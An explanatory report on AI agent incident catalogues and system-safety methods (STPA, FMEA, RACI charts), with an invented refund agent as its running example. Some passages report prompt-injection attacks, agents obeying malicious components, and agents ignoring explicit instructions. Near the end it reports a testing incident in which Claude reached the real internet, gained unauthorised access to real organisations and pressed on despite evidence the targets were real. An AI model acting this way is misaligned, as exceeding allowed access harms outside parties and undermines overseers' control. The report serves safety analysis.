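These figures, 75% for the system and 2% for the model, are shares of the variation in harm rates, not shares of blame. A weakness that all five models share raises the harm rate across a whole row, so it counts as a difference between replications. Similarly, if five equally skilled drivers each drive the same 108 roads and all skid on one icy bend, the bend explains the variation in accidents, but the drivers could still learn to brake earlier.

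The 2% also depends on which models the group compared. These five were released within a fairly short period and have similar average rates. A wider range of models would probably have given a larger share, since older and weaker models repeated 23 incidents that none of the five did. Although the share of the variance is small, the choice among these five can still matter to users, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm almost twice as often as GPT-5.6-luna.

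None of the five models had the lowest harm rate for every root cause, so an organisation could not have solved the problem by choosing the best model. It would have had to know which hazards its own system contained, such as a shared database or a saved sign-in. Someone has to look for these hazards, and a model provider usually can't see them.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Attackers play a larger role in a second catalogue, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation. The registry separates realised harm, which a real party suffered, from a demonstrated capability to cause harm.

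| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that its finder disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The 92 safety failures include destructive commands, unrequested publications and faults in controlling physical machines. They make up less than a fifth of the registry but nearly half of its 184 cases of realised harm. The registry is broader than ROGUE-AI's catalogue because it includes some self-directed machines that don't use generative AI, as well as cases where an AI system was attacked but took no action itself. Among generative systems in which the agent acted, 34 of the 81 records with realised harm (42%) were safety failures.

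ROGUE-AI's comparable share is 86%. Part of the gap arises because Wang and colleagues put attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate category. Adding those ten campaigns to the 72 incidents in the wild would lower the share only to 76%. The registry also starts three years earlier. Both catalogues show that serious harm often happens without an attacker, but their figures differ too much to support a general proportion.

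Kumar and colleagues say that their counts can't be used to calculate failure rates. Nobody knows how many agents ran without incident, and one record may describe a single deleted folder or a malware campaign with many victims. A few prolific publishers also strongly influence the results. Realised harm appears in 24% of the records on generative agents that acted, but in 40% when the ten largest sources are excluded. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could affect what they collected and how they labelled it.

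Among the generative agents in the registry, 8% of the records on copilots that need a person's approval involve realised harm, against 54% for fully autonomous agents. This comparison is a misleading measure of autonomy's effect because the records come from different kinds of sources. Almost all those on approval-gated copilots come from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, which seldom involve victims, while more than half of those on fully autonomous agents come from real attacks and safety failures. Kumar and colleagues therefore decline to draw any conclusion about the effect of autonomy.

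Kumar and colleagues instead use the registry to find out what a test leaves out. Their example is InjecAgent, a benchmark that places hostile instructions in the material an agent receives from its tools. Its 1,054 cases pair each of 62 attacks with each of 17 tools that a user might call. Kumar and colleagues found that these cases covered three of the registry's twelve attack surfaces, which are the kinds of system involved in an event: enterprise assistants, browser agents and coding agents. Every case had an attacker, so none tested the kind of failure found in the 92 safety records.

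InjecAgent is designed to test prompt injection, and a narrow benchmark can be a good one. The problem arises when a developer treats a good score on it as evidence that an agent is safe in general. Adding more injection cases wouldn't fix this, because an agent can resist every one of them and still delete the wrong folder. Kumar and colleagues suggest tests that vary the workload, the permissions and the state of the system, without any hostile text.

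### Faults in the service behind the model

Neither catalogue contains much information about failures in the computers and software that run a model. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) draws on Microsoft's internal incident records, including the engineers' discussions of each case. The records run from June 2020 to February 2024 and cover services such as Azure OpenAI, through which customers use OpenAI's models. To study causes, the researchers selected high-severity incidents with a detailed explanation, but Microsoft did not allow them to publish how many there were.

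| Root cause | Share of severe incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | A faulty processor makes a model return gibberish |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Engineers set up far too few copies of a model during maintenance |
| Code bug | 21.5% | An upload function accepts badly formatted training data |
| Customer usage | 14.1% | A customer's inefficient queries overload the service |
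| Operator error | 12.7% | An operator uses expired credentials |

All five causes lie outside the model, but the classification has no category for a fault in the model itself. Any such incident would have been classified under another heading, so the study can't establish that models never caused severe incidents. It does show a range of other causes, including hardware maintenance problems, which account for 17.8% of the incidents, and mistaken configuration settings, which account for 13.1%.

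Most of these incidents were failures of reliability, not safety. Slow or unavailable service was the main symptom in 49.8% of them, and failed deployments in 35.7%. In the remaining 14.5%, the service returned a bad answer, usually one of poor quality. In 3.8% of all incidents, a content filter let harmful material through or blocked legitimate requests, which is the closest the study comes to safety as most people would understand it.

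A reliability fault can become a safety problem, depending on what the customer uses the service for. An outage of a few minutes may only annoy chatbot users, but it could matter a great deal to a hospital that depends on the system. Some faults are also hard to distinguish from bad model behaviour. A user who receives gibberish cannot tell that a worn-out processor produced it. Chen and colleagues found that the same symptom often had several possible causes, including hardware, settings, code and misuse. In one kind of case, a program failed to handle an error during deployment, so an invalid model stayed in place and kept answering requests. A team that tested only the intended model would not find that fault.

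The data are old and come from one company during a period of rapid growth, when nearly half of its generative AI services were still in development or preview. The shares may be quite different today. But the categories are familiar from other cloud services, and hardware wear and expired credentials probably still cause failures even though models have become more capable.

### How the choice of cases affects the answer

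Two studies of failures reported on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults, reach nearly opposite conclusions about the model's role. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) examined 1,196 failures from public bug reports and proposed fixes in 229 projects. It attributed 51.7% to the agent's behaviour, 47.5% to outside conditions and 0.8% to a mixture. The most common type was a failure in an external tool or programming interface, at 26.3%. That type made up only 2.8% of a comparison set of 397 failures taken from research papers.

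A failed tool call shows why they record the source of a failure separately from its symptom. If the agent invents an invalid argument, they attribute the failure to the agent. If the request is valid but the service is down, they attribute it to an outside condition. If the tool returns malformed data and the agent fails to check it, both contributed. A user would see much the same error each time, but different people would have to fix it. In a small sample of failures with visible fixes, developers fixed all ten that came from outside conditions by changing something other than the agent. Of the seven attributed to the agent, developers fixed four in the agent itself and three by changing configuration, the framework or documentation.

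Interactions may be more common than the tiny mixed category suggests. Li and colleagues divided each bug report into steps with one fault each before assigning causes, which would tend to separate two faults that combined to produce a failure. They also warn that the shares describe public bug reports, not deployed agents. Developers can easily see that a service is down but may not notice a poor plan.

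Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, looked more narrowly at safety. From 16,586 reports about AI coding tools, they confirmed 547 safety failures in everyday use and rated 326 of them high or critical in severity. A failure could have several contributing factors. The most common, at 44.6%, was that the agent put its task ahead of an explicit instruction. In 25.8%, it failed to take special care with something sensitive, such as a file of passwords. Both factors look like weaknesses of the model.

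However, Al Hasan and Biswas excluded six agent frameworks because their bug reports mostly concerned tools, local set-up and usage rather than failures of the underlying model. This was reasonable for a study of how models misbehave, but the result can't be used to compare the model with the rest of the system, because the exclusion removed much of the data on the rest.

The labels also depend on judgment. In one case described by Al Hasan and Biswas, an agent relied on an eight-day-old notes file, wrongly concluded that a login process was broken and proposed deleting working code. They attribute this to hallucination, because the agent described a problem that didn't exist and never checked the live code. An operations manager might call it a failure to keep documentation current. Both descriptions are accurate, but each points to a different person who could have prevented the problem.

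In the most expensive example, a developer asked an agent to set up a database for a small dataset, and it chose one meant for a large company. The developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400, when the right set-up would have cost about $30. A spending alert would have caught the agent's mistake in the first month, whichever model the agent used.

The pattern is different again in research tasks. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) covers 800 analyses by eight combinations of model and harness across 100 tasks. Of 12,712 failures, 92.1% concerned the quality of the reasoning, such as unfaithful use of evidence or shallow analysis, and 7.9% concerned engineering problems such as crashes. These results are good evidence that a model's abilities still limit the quality of its work. They provide little evidence about safety, because a weak analysis need not harm anyone,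 and researchers who build a benchmark usually make sure that its tools and files work.

### How much the choice of model matters

ROGUE-AI also contains the clearest evidence that better models prevent some failures. The table gives the share of incident sessions that ended in harm, for selected groups of replications.

| Replications | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol |
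|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker (48) | 26% | 29% | 31% | 20% | 24% |
| Untrusted instruction (43) | 0% | 28% | 22% | 7% | 9% |
| Untrusted component (13) | 62% | 67% | 62% | 49% | 73% |
| Wrong target (10) | 18% | 21% | 21% | 21% | 17% |

The five models differ greatly in how they handle untrusted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions with such instructions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in more than a quarter. The models are almost indistinguishable on wrong targets, although ten replications are too few to detect a small difference. In real deployments, untrusted instructions rarely caused harm, and wrong targets were the most common cause. Choosing a different model from these five would therefore have helped least with the most common cause of harm.

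The models resist prompt injection, but not completely. In twelve replications of published injection exploits against commercial products, the five models together caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. This was partly due to the set-up, because the hostile text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 sessions with a log. Wang and colleagues later revised eight of the twelve replications to follow the original products more closely. Five of the eight then worked against GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, and between none and four worked against each of the main models. An attacker who writes a malicious tool is more likely to succeed than one who hides text in an email. Untrusted components caused harm in about half to three quarters of sessions, often because a user had asked the agent to install one and the agent followed the component's instructions.

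Even when a hazard was visible, models often failed to recognise it. Wang and colleagues examined 164 harmful sessions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had already read something that revealed the hazard, but it did not name the danger before acting in any of them. Warnings that stated the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models. Gemini and DeepSeek went ahead with the hazard in plain view in 15 and 22 of their 49 harmful sessions respectively, while GPT-5.6-luna never did so in its 34. A hazard-free environment would not have revealed this difference between models.

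Results from Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, offer some evidence of improvement. Wang and colleagues tested it on 63 of the replications, and it caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five main models on the same 63. It also avoided harm in five replications where at least four of the earlier models had caused it. In one of these, an agent tidying a user's documents copies files that are stored online and appear on the computer only as empty placeholders. The copies are empty too, and the agent then deletes the originals. Sonnet 5.5 avoided this mistake even though the placeholders were still there.

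The improvement over the best earlier model is uncertain because the margin of error for the 12% runs from 9% to 18%. The comparison also leaves out 15 replications because of a set-up error and another 30 because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies, so nobody knows what the model would have done in those 30.

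## Mapping the system and finding hazards between its parts

Wang and colleagues could test models against known hazards because they had built the hazards themselves, but a deployer has to find the hazards in its own system. It needs a map of the parts and their connections, and a way to work out how the parts could combine to cause harm even when each one works as intended. Engineers in aviation, rail and defence look for such combinations with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method that Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in *STPA Handbook* for people using it on real projects.

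### The boundary of an invented refund agent

Imagine an online shop that uses an agent to handle refund requests. The shop and all its figures are invented. The agent receives 2,000 requests a day, for $40 on average. For each request it looks up the order, decides whether the shop's policy allows a refund, pays the customer and sends an email. The system has eight parts:

- the model service, run by an outside company, which interprets requests and proposes actions
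- the harness, which passes information to the model and carries out its proposals
- the order-lookup tool, which fetches the details of an order
- the payment tool, which sends refunds by bank transfer
- the email tool, which writes to customers
- the order database, which stores every sale and refund
- monitoring, which keeps logs and raises alerts
- the support staff, who take difficult cases and can pause the agent

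Someone had to decide to draw the system's boundary around these eight parts. Leveson and Thomas advise including whatever the designers have some control over. The designers of a nuclear plant can't control the wind, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material into it. Similarly, the shop can control what it pays but can't make a customer return an overpayment, so customers and their banks are outside the boundary.

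The model service belongs inside the boundary, even though the shop can't retrain the model, because the shop chooses the model, decides what to send it and decides whether to act on its proposals. Kroll and colleagues would draw the boundary much wider, to include procurement, the choice of metrics, approval processes and the incentives of the people involved. A map showing all of that would be hard to use, but their list is a good check for omissions. For example, the eight parts don't include whoever writes the refund policy.

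### Nine connections and what each side assumes

The invented agent has nine connections between its parts. For each connection, the last column gives one assumption that could be wrong.

| Connection | What passes between them | An assumption to record |
|---|---|---|
| Harness and model service | Instructions, requests and tool results go out; proposed actions come back | The model is the version the shop tested |
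| Harness and order-lookup tool | An order number goes out; the date, status and amount come back | The amount is in dollars |
| Order-lookup tool and order database | A query goes out; a stored record comes back | The record is up to date |
| Harness and payment tool | An order number and refund amount go out; a confirmation comes back | The harness has checked the amount |
| Payment tool and order database | Notice of each refund | The notice arrives before the customer can ask again |
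| Harness and email tool | A message and an address | The address belongs to the buyer |
| Harness and monitoring | A log of requests, tool calls and errors | A request without an error went well |
| Monitoring and support staff | Alerts | Someone reads alerts at night |
| Support staff and harness | Difficult cases go to staff; replies and pause commands come back | Staff can tell when to pause the agent |

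A team that draws this map alone will probably record only its own assumptions. The shop should ask the people at both ends of each connection the same questions: what unit and format the data use, how old the data may be, what happens if there is no response, and who gives notice of a change. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) notes that analysts typically consult designers, managers, operators and policymakers for STPA, because each has specialised knowledge of a different aspect of the system. In the shop, for example, only the support staff may know that nobody reads the alerts on Sundays.

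Suppose the lookup tool's team says the specification defines the output as "the order total, as a number", and that it announces format changes in its release notes. The harness team says amounts are in dollars, as they always have been, and it doesn't read the release notes. Both descriptions are accurate, but if the lookup team switched to cents and announced it in the release notes, the harness team could miss the change.

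Nobody compares them, and the lookup team changes the tool to return whole numbers of cents, a sensible way to avoid rounding errors. A $40 order now comes back as 4000. The model's instructions state that amounts are in dollars, so the model proposes a refund of $4,000. The harness confirms that the order exists and the request is in the right format, which is all its specification requires. The payment tool then sends the requested $4,000, and monitoring logs a successful refund.

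The shop has lost $3,960 even though every part met its own specification. If the agent granted every request, at about 83 an hour, the shop would overpay by roughly $330,000 in the first hour. A model might detect that $4,000 is too much for a T-shirt, but the lookup tool in this example doesn't return a product description. Safety is an emergent property of the whole system, so the shop needs a method that starts there rather than with individual parts.

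### Losses, hazards and safety constraints

STPA begins with losses, which are outcomes the people affected would find unacceptable. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing those people, asking what each values and turning each value into a loss. For the invented shop, the list might include the loss of its own money, customers' money and customers' privacy. The list should leave out causes such as "human error".

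People may disagree about which losses belong on the list. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), an earlier adaptation of STPA to AI, points out that engineers have traditionally used the method where people agree on what is unsafe, such as an aircraft crash. A customer would count a wrongly refused refund as a loss, while the shop's finance department might not. The shop has to settle this before continuing, because the analysis covers only the ways that listed losses could occur.

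The next task is to name the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are at their worst. The hazard here is that the shop pays a customer more than it owes. Some customers would return the extra money, but in the worst case they would keep it.

"The lookup tool returns the wrong unit" would be a poor description of the hazard because it names a cause. An analyst who started there could overlook other causes of an overpayment, such as paying the same refund twice. "The shop makes an unsafe refund" would also be a poor description because it doesn't specify what makes a refund unsafe. Leveson and Thomas recommend keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and adding detail later.

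Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, a condition the system must meet to prevent the hazard. For the unit error, the constraint is that a refund must not exceed what the customer paid. If the shop does overpay, another constraint requires it to detect this and stop further overpayments. Neither constraint specifies a solution, such as a spending cap or an approval step. Leveson and Thomas warn against choosing one this early, because a better one may go unnoticed.

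### The control structure

The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. A controller is a person, team or program that gives commands to something else and receives feedback about it. Controllers with more authority go higher up, so commands go down the page and feedback goes up. In the invented shop, the support staff are at the top because they can pause the agent. Below them are the harness and model, then the payment tool, then the money it sends.

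An arrow in this drawing means only that a command exists. Leveson and Thomas stress that including a command in a control structure doesn't mean it will be obeyed, so the arrow from the support staff to the harness doesn't show that pausing the agent works.

Each controller acts on a process model, its information about the thing it controls. This information can be wrong even when the software works perfectly. In teaching slides, Thomas (2024) attributes the Mars Polar Lander crash to its computer's process model, which wrongly indicated that the craft was on the surface.

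An analyst works out what feedback a controller needs by starting from its responsibility. For example, an aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs the speed of the wheels to detect skids. The same reasoning applies to the refund agent.

| Controller | Responsibility | Information it needs | Feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Propose refunds that follow the policy | What the customer paid | A number without a unit |
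| Harness | Pass on only permitted payments | Whether the refund exceeds the price | The same number without a unit |
| Support staff | Pause the agent if it pays wrongly | How much money is going out | Counts of requests and errors, but no sums |

This table exposes two gaps. The harness has no independent record of the price to check the model's proposal against. The support staff can stop the payments but can't see them, because the map has no connection between the payment tool and monitoring. Leveson and Thomas note that simply drawing a control structure can make such flaws obvious.

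### Four kinds of unsafe control action

A command, or control action, is unsafe if it leads to a hazard in a particular context. STPA lists four ways this can happen: the controller fails to give the command, gives it when it causes a hazard, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or, if the command is continuous, stops it too soon or continues it too long. The table applies all four to two commands in the invented shop.

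| Problem | "Pay this refund" (harness to payment tool) | "Pause" (support staff to harness) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The customer is owed a refund and the harness doesn't send it | The agent is overpaying and staff don't pause it |
| Harmful when given | The harness sends more than the customer paid | Staff pause a working agent while customers wait for money |
| Mistimed | The harness sends the refund before the goods come back | Staff pause the agent after hundreds of overpayments |
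| Wrong duration | Does not apply, because a payment is a single act | Staff restart the agent before anyone has corrected the unit |

The unit error belongs in the second row. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider what would happen if the quantity in a command were too large or too small. An analyst who follows this advice will consider an excessive refund even if they know nothing about cents.

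The entry describes the actual situation, that the customer paid less than the refund, not the model's misreading of the price. The next step identifies the cause of that situation. The entry stays on the list even if the shop already has a safeguard against overpayment, because the safeguard might not work.

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, meaning that any unsafe command will fit one of them. An analyst can still fail to think of a situation in which a command is unsafe. For example, a team that had never considered returned goods would miss the early refund.

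Each unsafe command also produces a constraint on a particular controller. For the unit error, the harness must not send a refund larger than the price the customer paid. This constraint is more useful to the harness team than the one on the whole shop, because it specifies which part has to change.

### Loss scenarios

The last step is to explain how an unsafe command could arise. The controller might have failed, followed a bad rule, received a bad command from a higher-level controller or had wrong information. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose software brakes automatically on landing. On a wet runway the wheels may slide without turning fast enough to indicate a landing, so even if every sensor is working, the software treats the aircraft as still in the air and does not brake.

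In the refund agent's scenario, a customer asks for a refund on a $40 order, and the lookup tool returns the price in cents, as 4000. The harness passes the number to the model without a unit. The model has been instructed that amounts are in dollars, so it proposes a $4,000 refund. The harness has no other record of the price to check this against, so it sends the refund to the payment tool. The support staff see a normal number of refunds and no errors, so they don't stop the agent.

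Leveson and Thomas consider it a common mistake to list isolated causes, such as "wrong unit", instead of telling the whole story. The story shows several places where the shop could prevent the loss or limit it:

- The lookup tool must return a unit with every amount.
- The lookup team must not change the format until the harness team has tested the change.
- The harness must check each refund against a record of the original payment that does not come from the lookup tool.
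- Monitoring must report the total paid out, and staff must be able to pause the agent within a set time.

The rate of loss helps set that time. The agent handles about 14 requests every ten minutes, so each ten-minute delay could cost the shop about $55,000. A limit on payments would reduce the damage further, and each of these constraints needs an owner.

STPA also covers safe commands that don't take effect. Support staff might pause the agent promptly, but the payment tool could still send the refunds already in its queue. The shop would find this out by testing the pause command, not by reading the harness's specification.

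### Comparison with failure mode analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method that works from the parts upwards. An analyst lists the components, the ways each could fail and the effect of each failure on the rest of the system. For the refund agent, this would be a good way to discover that the payment tool might send the money but fail to confirm it, so the harness retries and the customer receives two refunds.

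The unit error is easier to miss with FMEA because no component fails. FMEA directs attention to how the lookup tool could break, though a careful analyst might still list "amount in an unexpected unit". STPA starts from the overpayment and works back to the information it was based on, which leads to the lookup tool whether or not the tool is faulty.

In the handbook's introduction, Leveson argues that studying components separately works only if they behave the same way alone as they do together. In one example, the manufacturer of an aircraft battery had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Another system should have directed the smoke away from the cabin, but the battery fault also shut off that system's power. An engineer who examined the smoke system separately would have counted it as protection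 against the fault that disabled it.

Leveson also claims that, in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that traditional methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. This is a strong claim from one of the method's creators, and the handbook supports it mainly by referring readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. It isn't enough reason to abandon FMEA, whose assumptions Leveson says were close enough to true for older electromechanical systems. The shop could use STPA for the agent as a whole and FMEA for parts whose breakdown would be costly, such as the payment tool.

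STPA considers the worst case, so it can leave a small team with a long list of problems and no indication of which are likely. The shop can rank them by the losses they lead to, but it will need another way to estimate their likelihood.

### What happened when researchers applied STPA to AI

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar assistant that is the closest published parallel to the refund agent. The assistant has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. In the example, a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and emails the colleagues involved, but the email reveals what the appointment is for. Each tool does what it should, and the harm comes from using them together.

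Doshi and colleagues follow a simplified version of STPA. The user values privacy and the other attendees value prompt notice, so the losses are leaked information and late notice of a change. They derive two requirements from these losses. Emails must not include private details unless the user authorises it, and the agent must notify every attendee after a change. They then turn the requirements into exact rules that software outside the model can enforce.

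To test the rules, they built a formal model of the assistant and had a program search every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the assistant reschedule meetings. The result applies to a simplified model, not a working product, and depends on each tool correctly labelling its data as private or public. The refund agent has the same weakness, since an amount labelled with the wrong unit would pass through the harness just as an unlabelled one did.

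*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the full STPA method to an agent that does research inside an AI company. According to Mylius, the safety frameworks of frontier developers mention workshops and discussions with experts but don't describe any systematic way of identifying hazards. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss, and recommends using it alongside capability thresholds and model evaluations.

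This evidence shows what an analysis can uncover, but not whether it prevents accidents. Mylius also cites a pilot study at Google that comes closer to measuring a practical benefit. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months, and finding the defects they identified earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". However, Google was studying the reliability of its services, and the figure is an estimate made in hindsight.

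A company can also draw a control structure and find that a command has no controller. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied the published safety documents of frontier developers and used them to model a typical company with an internal coding agent. Four important control actions had no named person or team to carry them out:

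- maintaining the policy on who and what has access
- assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the agent
- reporting incidents

The documents identified someone with the authority to expand a deployment, but nobody with the authority to reduce one. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have assigned these duties without publishing the names. But outsiders can't verify that, and California law already requires the risk assessments and summaries.

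In one of the unsafe commands they found, the safety team shuts down the agent only after it has produced harmful output, which closely resembles the late pause in the invented shop. They suggest two general causes, neither of which a better model would fix: the team may recognise the danger but take too long to get approval, or the warning may exist but reach the team late.

Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method to study how safeguards deteriorate in normal use. If a company upgrades its model overnight, for example, its monitoring may still be set up for the old one. The shop should therefore revise its map whenever a part changes, including one that somebody else runs.

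Carlucci and colleagues relied on public documents for their study, so they couldn't confirm that any of the hazards occur in practice. They don't rank the hazards, and they expect that other analysts would draw different control structures from the same sources. They also had one language model propose the loss scenarios and another group them, and they warn that such help can skew the selection and leave gaps.

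An AI tool used for hazard analysis is itself a system that needs its own map. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool, counting the model, the software that checks its output and the on-call engineer among the controllers. The hazards identified in the paper include unlogged model calls and a report emailed with errors still in it.

### Anthropic, Irregular and the internet connection

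In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a wrong assumption about internet access had caused real harm. Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities in exercises, some built by outside partners. The model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the test machines, part of an environment built by the evaluation firm Irregular, were online. In three incidents, Claude reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

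Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and reports that neither knew about it. The error lasted for months. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic later found a fourth from January. The affected organisations weren't a reliable source of warnings either, since the two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing.

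Either company could have discovered the problem. Anthropic says it would have helped to check every route to the internet before the tests, watch the logs as the tests ran, and review the transcripts and network records more thoroughly afterwards. It doesn't say which company was supposed to confirm that the machines were offline. This is only Anthropic's side, because Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was still under way (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

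In STPA's terms, the people running the tests had a wrong process model and no feedback to correct it. They passed their mistake on to Claude by stating it as fact in the prompt. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

Anthropic now asks its partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the machines are set up wrongly, whereas a claim becomes false. The invented shop could similarly replace its statement that amounts are in dollars with an instruction not to propose a refund unless the amount comes with a unit.

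In July, Anthropic described the incidents involving Claude as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. By September, it had concluded that this was too generous. Its models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. One model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the trials when Anthropic reran parts of the incident.

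Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been offline as intended. The two conclusions are compatible because the open connection was the hazard and the models failed to avoid it. The same combination caused most of the harm in ROGUE-AI's replications.

Claude reached organisations outside any boundary that Anthropic or Irregular would have drawn around the test. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which Anthropic says prompted its own review, is another reason to consider what a system could do to outside services that many organisations share. An analyst can leave these services off the list of parts but should include harm to them in the list of losses.

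Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That avoids an argument about blame, but someone still has to confirm that the machines are offline before the next test. That person also needs the authority to cancel the test if the machines are still online.

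## Naming an accountable owner for every part and every connection

The invented shop's map shows that the harness gets prices from the order-lookup tool, but not who may change the format of those prices or who has to stop the agent if the prices are wrong. To settle this, the shop has to name a person responsible for each of the eight parts and nine connections, and another for the system as a whole.

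### The RACI chart

Many firms record such decisions in a RACI (responsible, accountable, consulted, informed) chart, a table with a row for each piece of work. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) includes one for companies that hand much of their computing to agents, but the book is conceptual and reports no results from using the chart.

Several engineers are responsible for doing the work on the shop's payment tool, and the payments lead is accountable for its safety. The payments lead consults the finance department before changing the tool and informs the support manager afterwards.

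The unit error arose because the lookup team did not have to consult the harness team about the change to cents. It put the change in its release notes, which at best informed the harness team. A duty to consult would have made the lookup team wait for a reply.

A row can list several responsible people but only one accountable person. Suppose the payments lead and the head of the harness team were both accountable for checking refunds against the price. Each could reasonably assume that the other had done it. If they disagreed about a limit, neither could settle it, and after an overpayment each could blame the other. The harness and the payment tool can still both check the amount, as long as one person is accountable for whether the checks are good enough.

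The owner also has to be a particular person. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, begin their assessments by finding named individuals for six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. When they tried this on a system that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, three of the seven people they interviewed were each a designer, a developer and a deployer. A chart that made "the developer" accountable would have referred to all three. A job title will do if only one person holds it at a time, and the chart stays correct when that person resigns and is replaced. The owner would also need deputies for nights and holidays.

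### Why connections need their own rows

The rows of a responsibility chart are usually stages of a project or parts of a product. Kim and colleagues cross their six roles with the stages of an AI system's life, from deciding what problem it should solve to monitoring it in use. This suits their purpose of working out whom an outside assessor should question about what. But someone could fill in the whole chart without mentioning the connection between a harness and a lookup tool, because that connection is not a stage.

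A chart that names owners only for parts has the same gap. Suppose the shop had named an owner for each of its eight parts before the change to cents. The orders lead (who runs the lookup team), the agent lead (who runs the harness team) and the payments lead could each have shown that their own part was in order while the shop overpaid its customers.

Each connection needs an owner too, and the receiver of the data is a good default. The receiver's part acts on the data, so that is where an error turns into harm, and the receiver has the best reason to test for it. The sender hears of a change first but has little to lose from it. A manager above both has power over both sides but is unlikely to know that a data field has changed.

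The receiver also needs to be able to act without the sender's cooperation, most simply by cutting the connection. Suppose the shop's warehouse also uses the lookup tool and needs prices in cents by Monday. The agent lead can't reasonably hold up the warehouse, but can disconnect the agent until the harness team has tested the new format. Some customers would meanwhile wait a day or two for their refunds.

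### Aviation's accountable executive

In aviation, the law establishes who is accountable for a whole system. *Safety Management Systems* (2015), in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets out the US rules for airlines. A 2024 amendment extended them to charter operators and many aircraft manufacturers, most of which have until May 2027 to comply.

Each of these businesses must name an accountable executive, who has final authority over the operations its certificate covers, controls the money and staff they require, and remains ultimately responsible for their safety. The rules also require enough managers to coordinate the safety work, help identify hazards, monitor whether safeguards work and report to the executive. The business must specify which levels of management may accept a risk.

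The rules also cover connections. A company analysing a system must consider the system's interfaces. If the company finds a hazard in its operating environment, it must notify any other organisation it knows of that contributes to the safety of its services and could deal with the hazard. eCFR's *Components of Airport Safety Management System* requires airports to identify their own accountable executives, so a single flight can depend on several executives, each answering for one organisation.

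The most useful test to borrow for choosing an owner is who controls the money and staff. The shop's head of refunds runs the agent day to day but has no authority over the people who maintain the order database. In this invented company, the operations director has authority over every team on the map, so the director should own the whole system, and the head of refunds can manage it on the director's behalf. The test works for small organisations too. A pilot who runs a one-person business doesn't have to designate other managers but still counts as the accountable executive.

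Aviation's outside enforcement is harder to copy. An airline needs a certificate to operate, and the aviation authority can demand evidence that the airline's safety system meets the rules. Nobody certifies the shop's refund agent, so the operations director is accountable mostly in name unless the chief executive or the board asks for an account.

### Banking's three lines of defence

Banks often divide risk management into three lines of defence. The staff whose work creates a risk own it, a separate risk team challenges their decisions, and internal auditors check whether the arrangement works.

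Writers on AI governance often cite SR 11-7, American guidance from 2011 on the risks of banks' quantitative models, but it is no longer in force. On 17 April, the Federal Reserve's letter *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it with SR 26-2, and a bulletin from the OCC, the regulator of national banks, *Model Risk Management* (2026), withdrew that agency's version. Kim and colleagues, whose paper appeared in June, still give SR 11-7 as an example of a standard that assessors should check.

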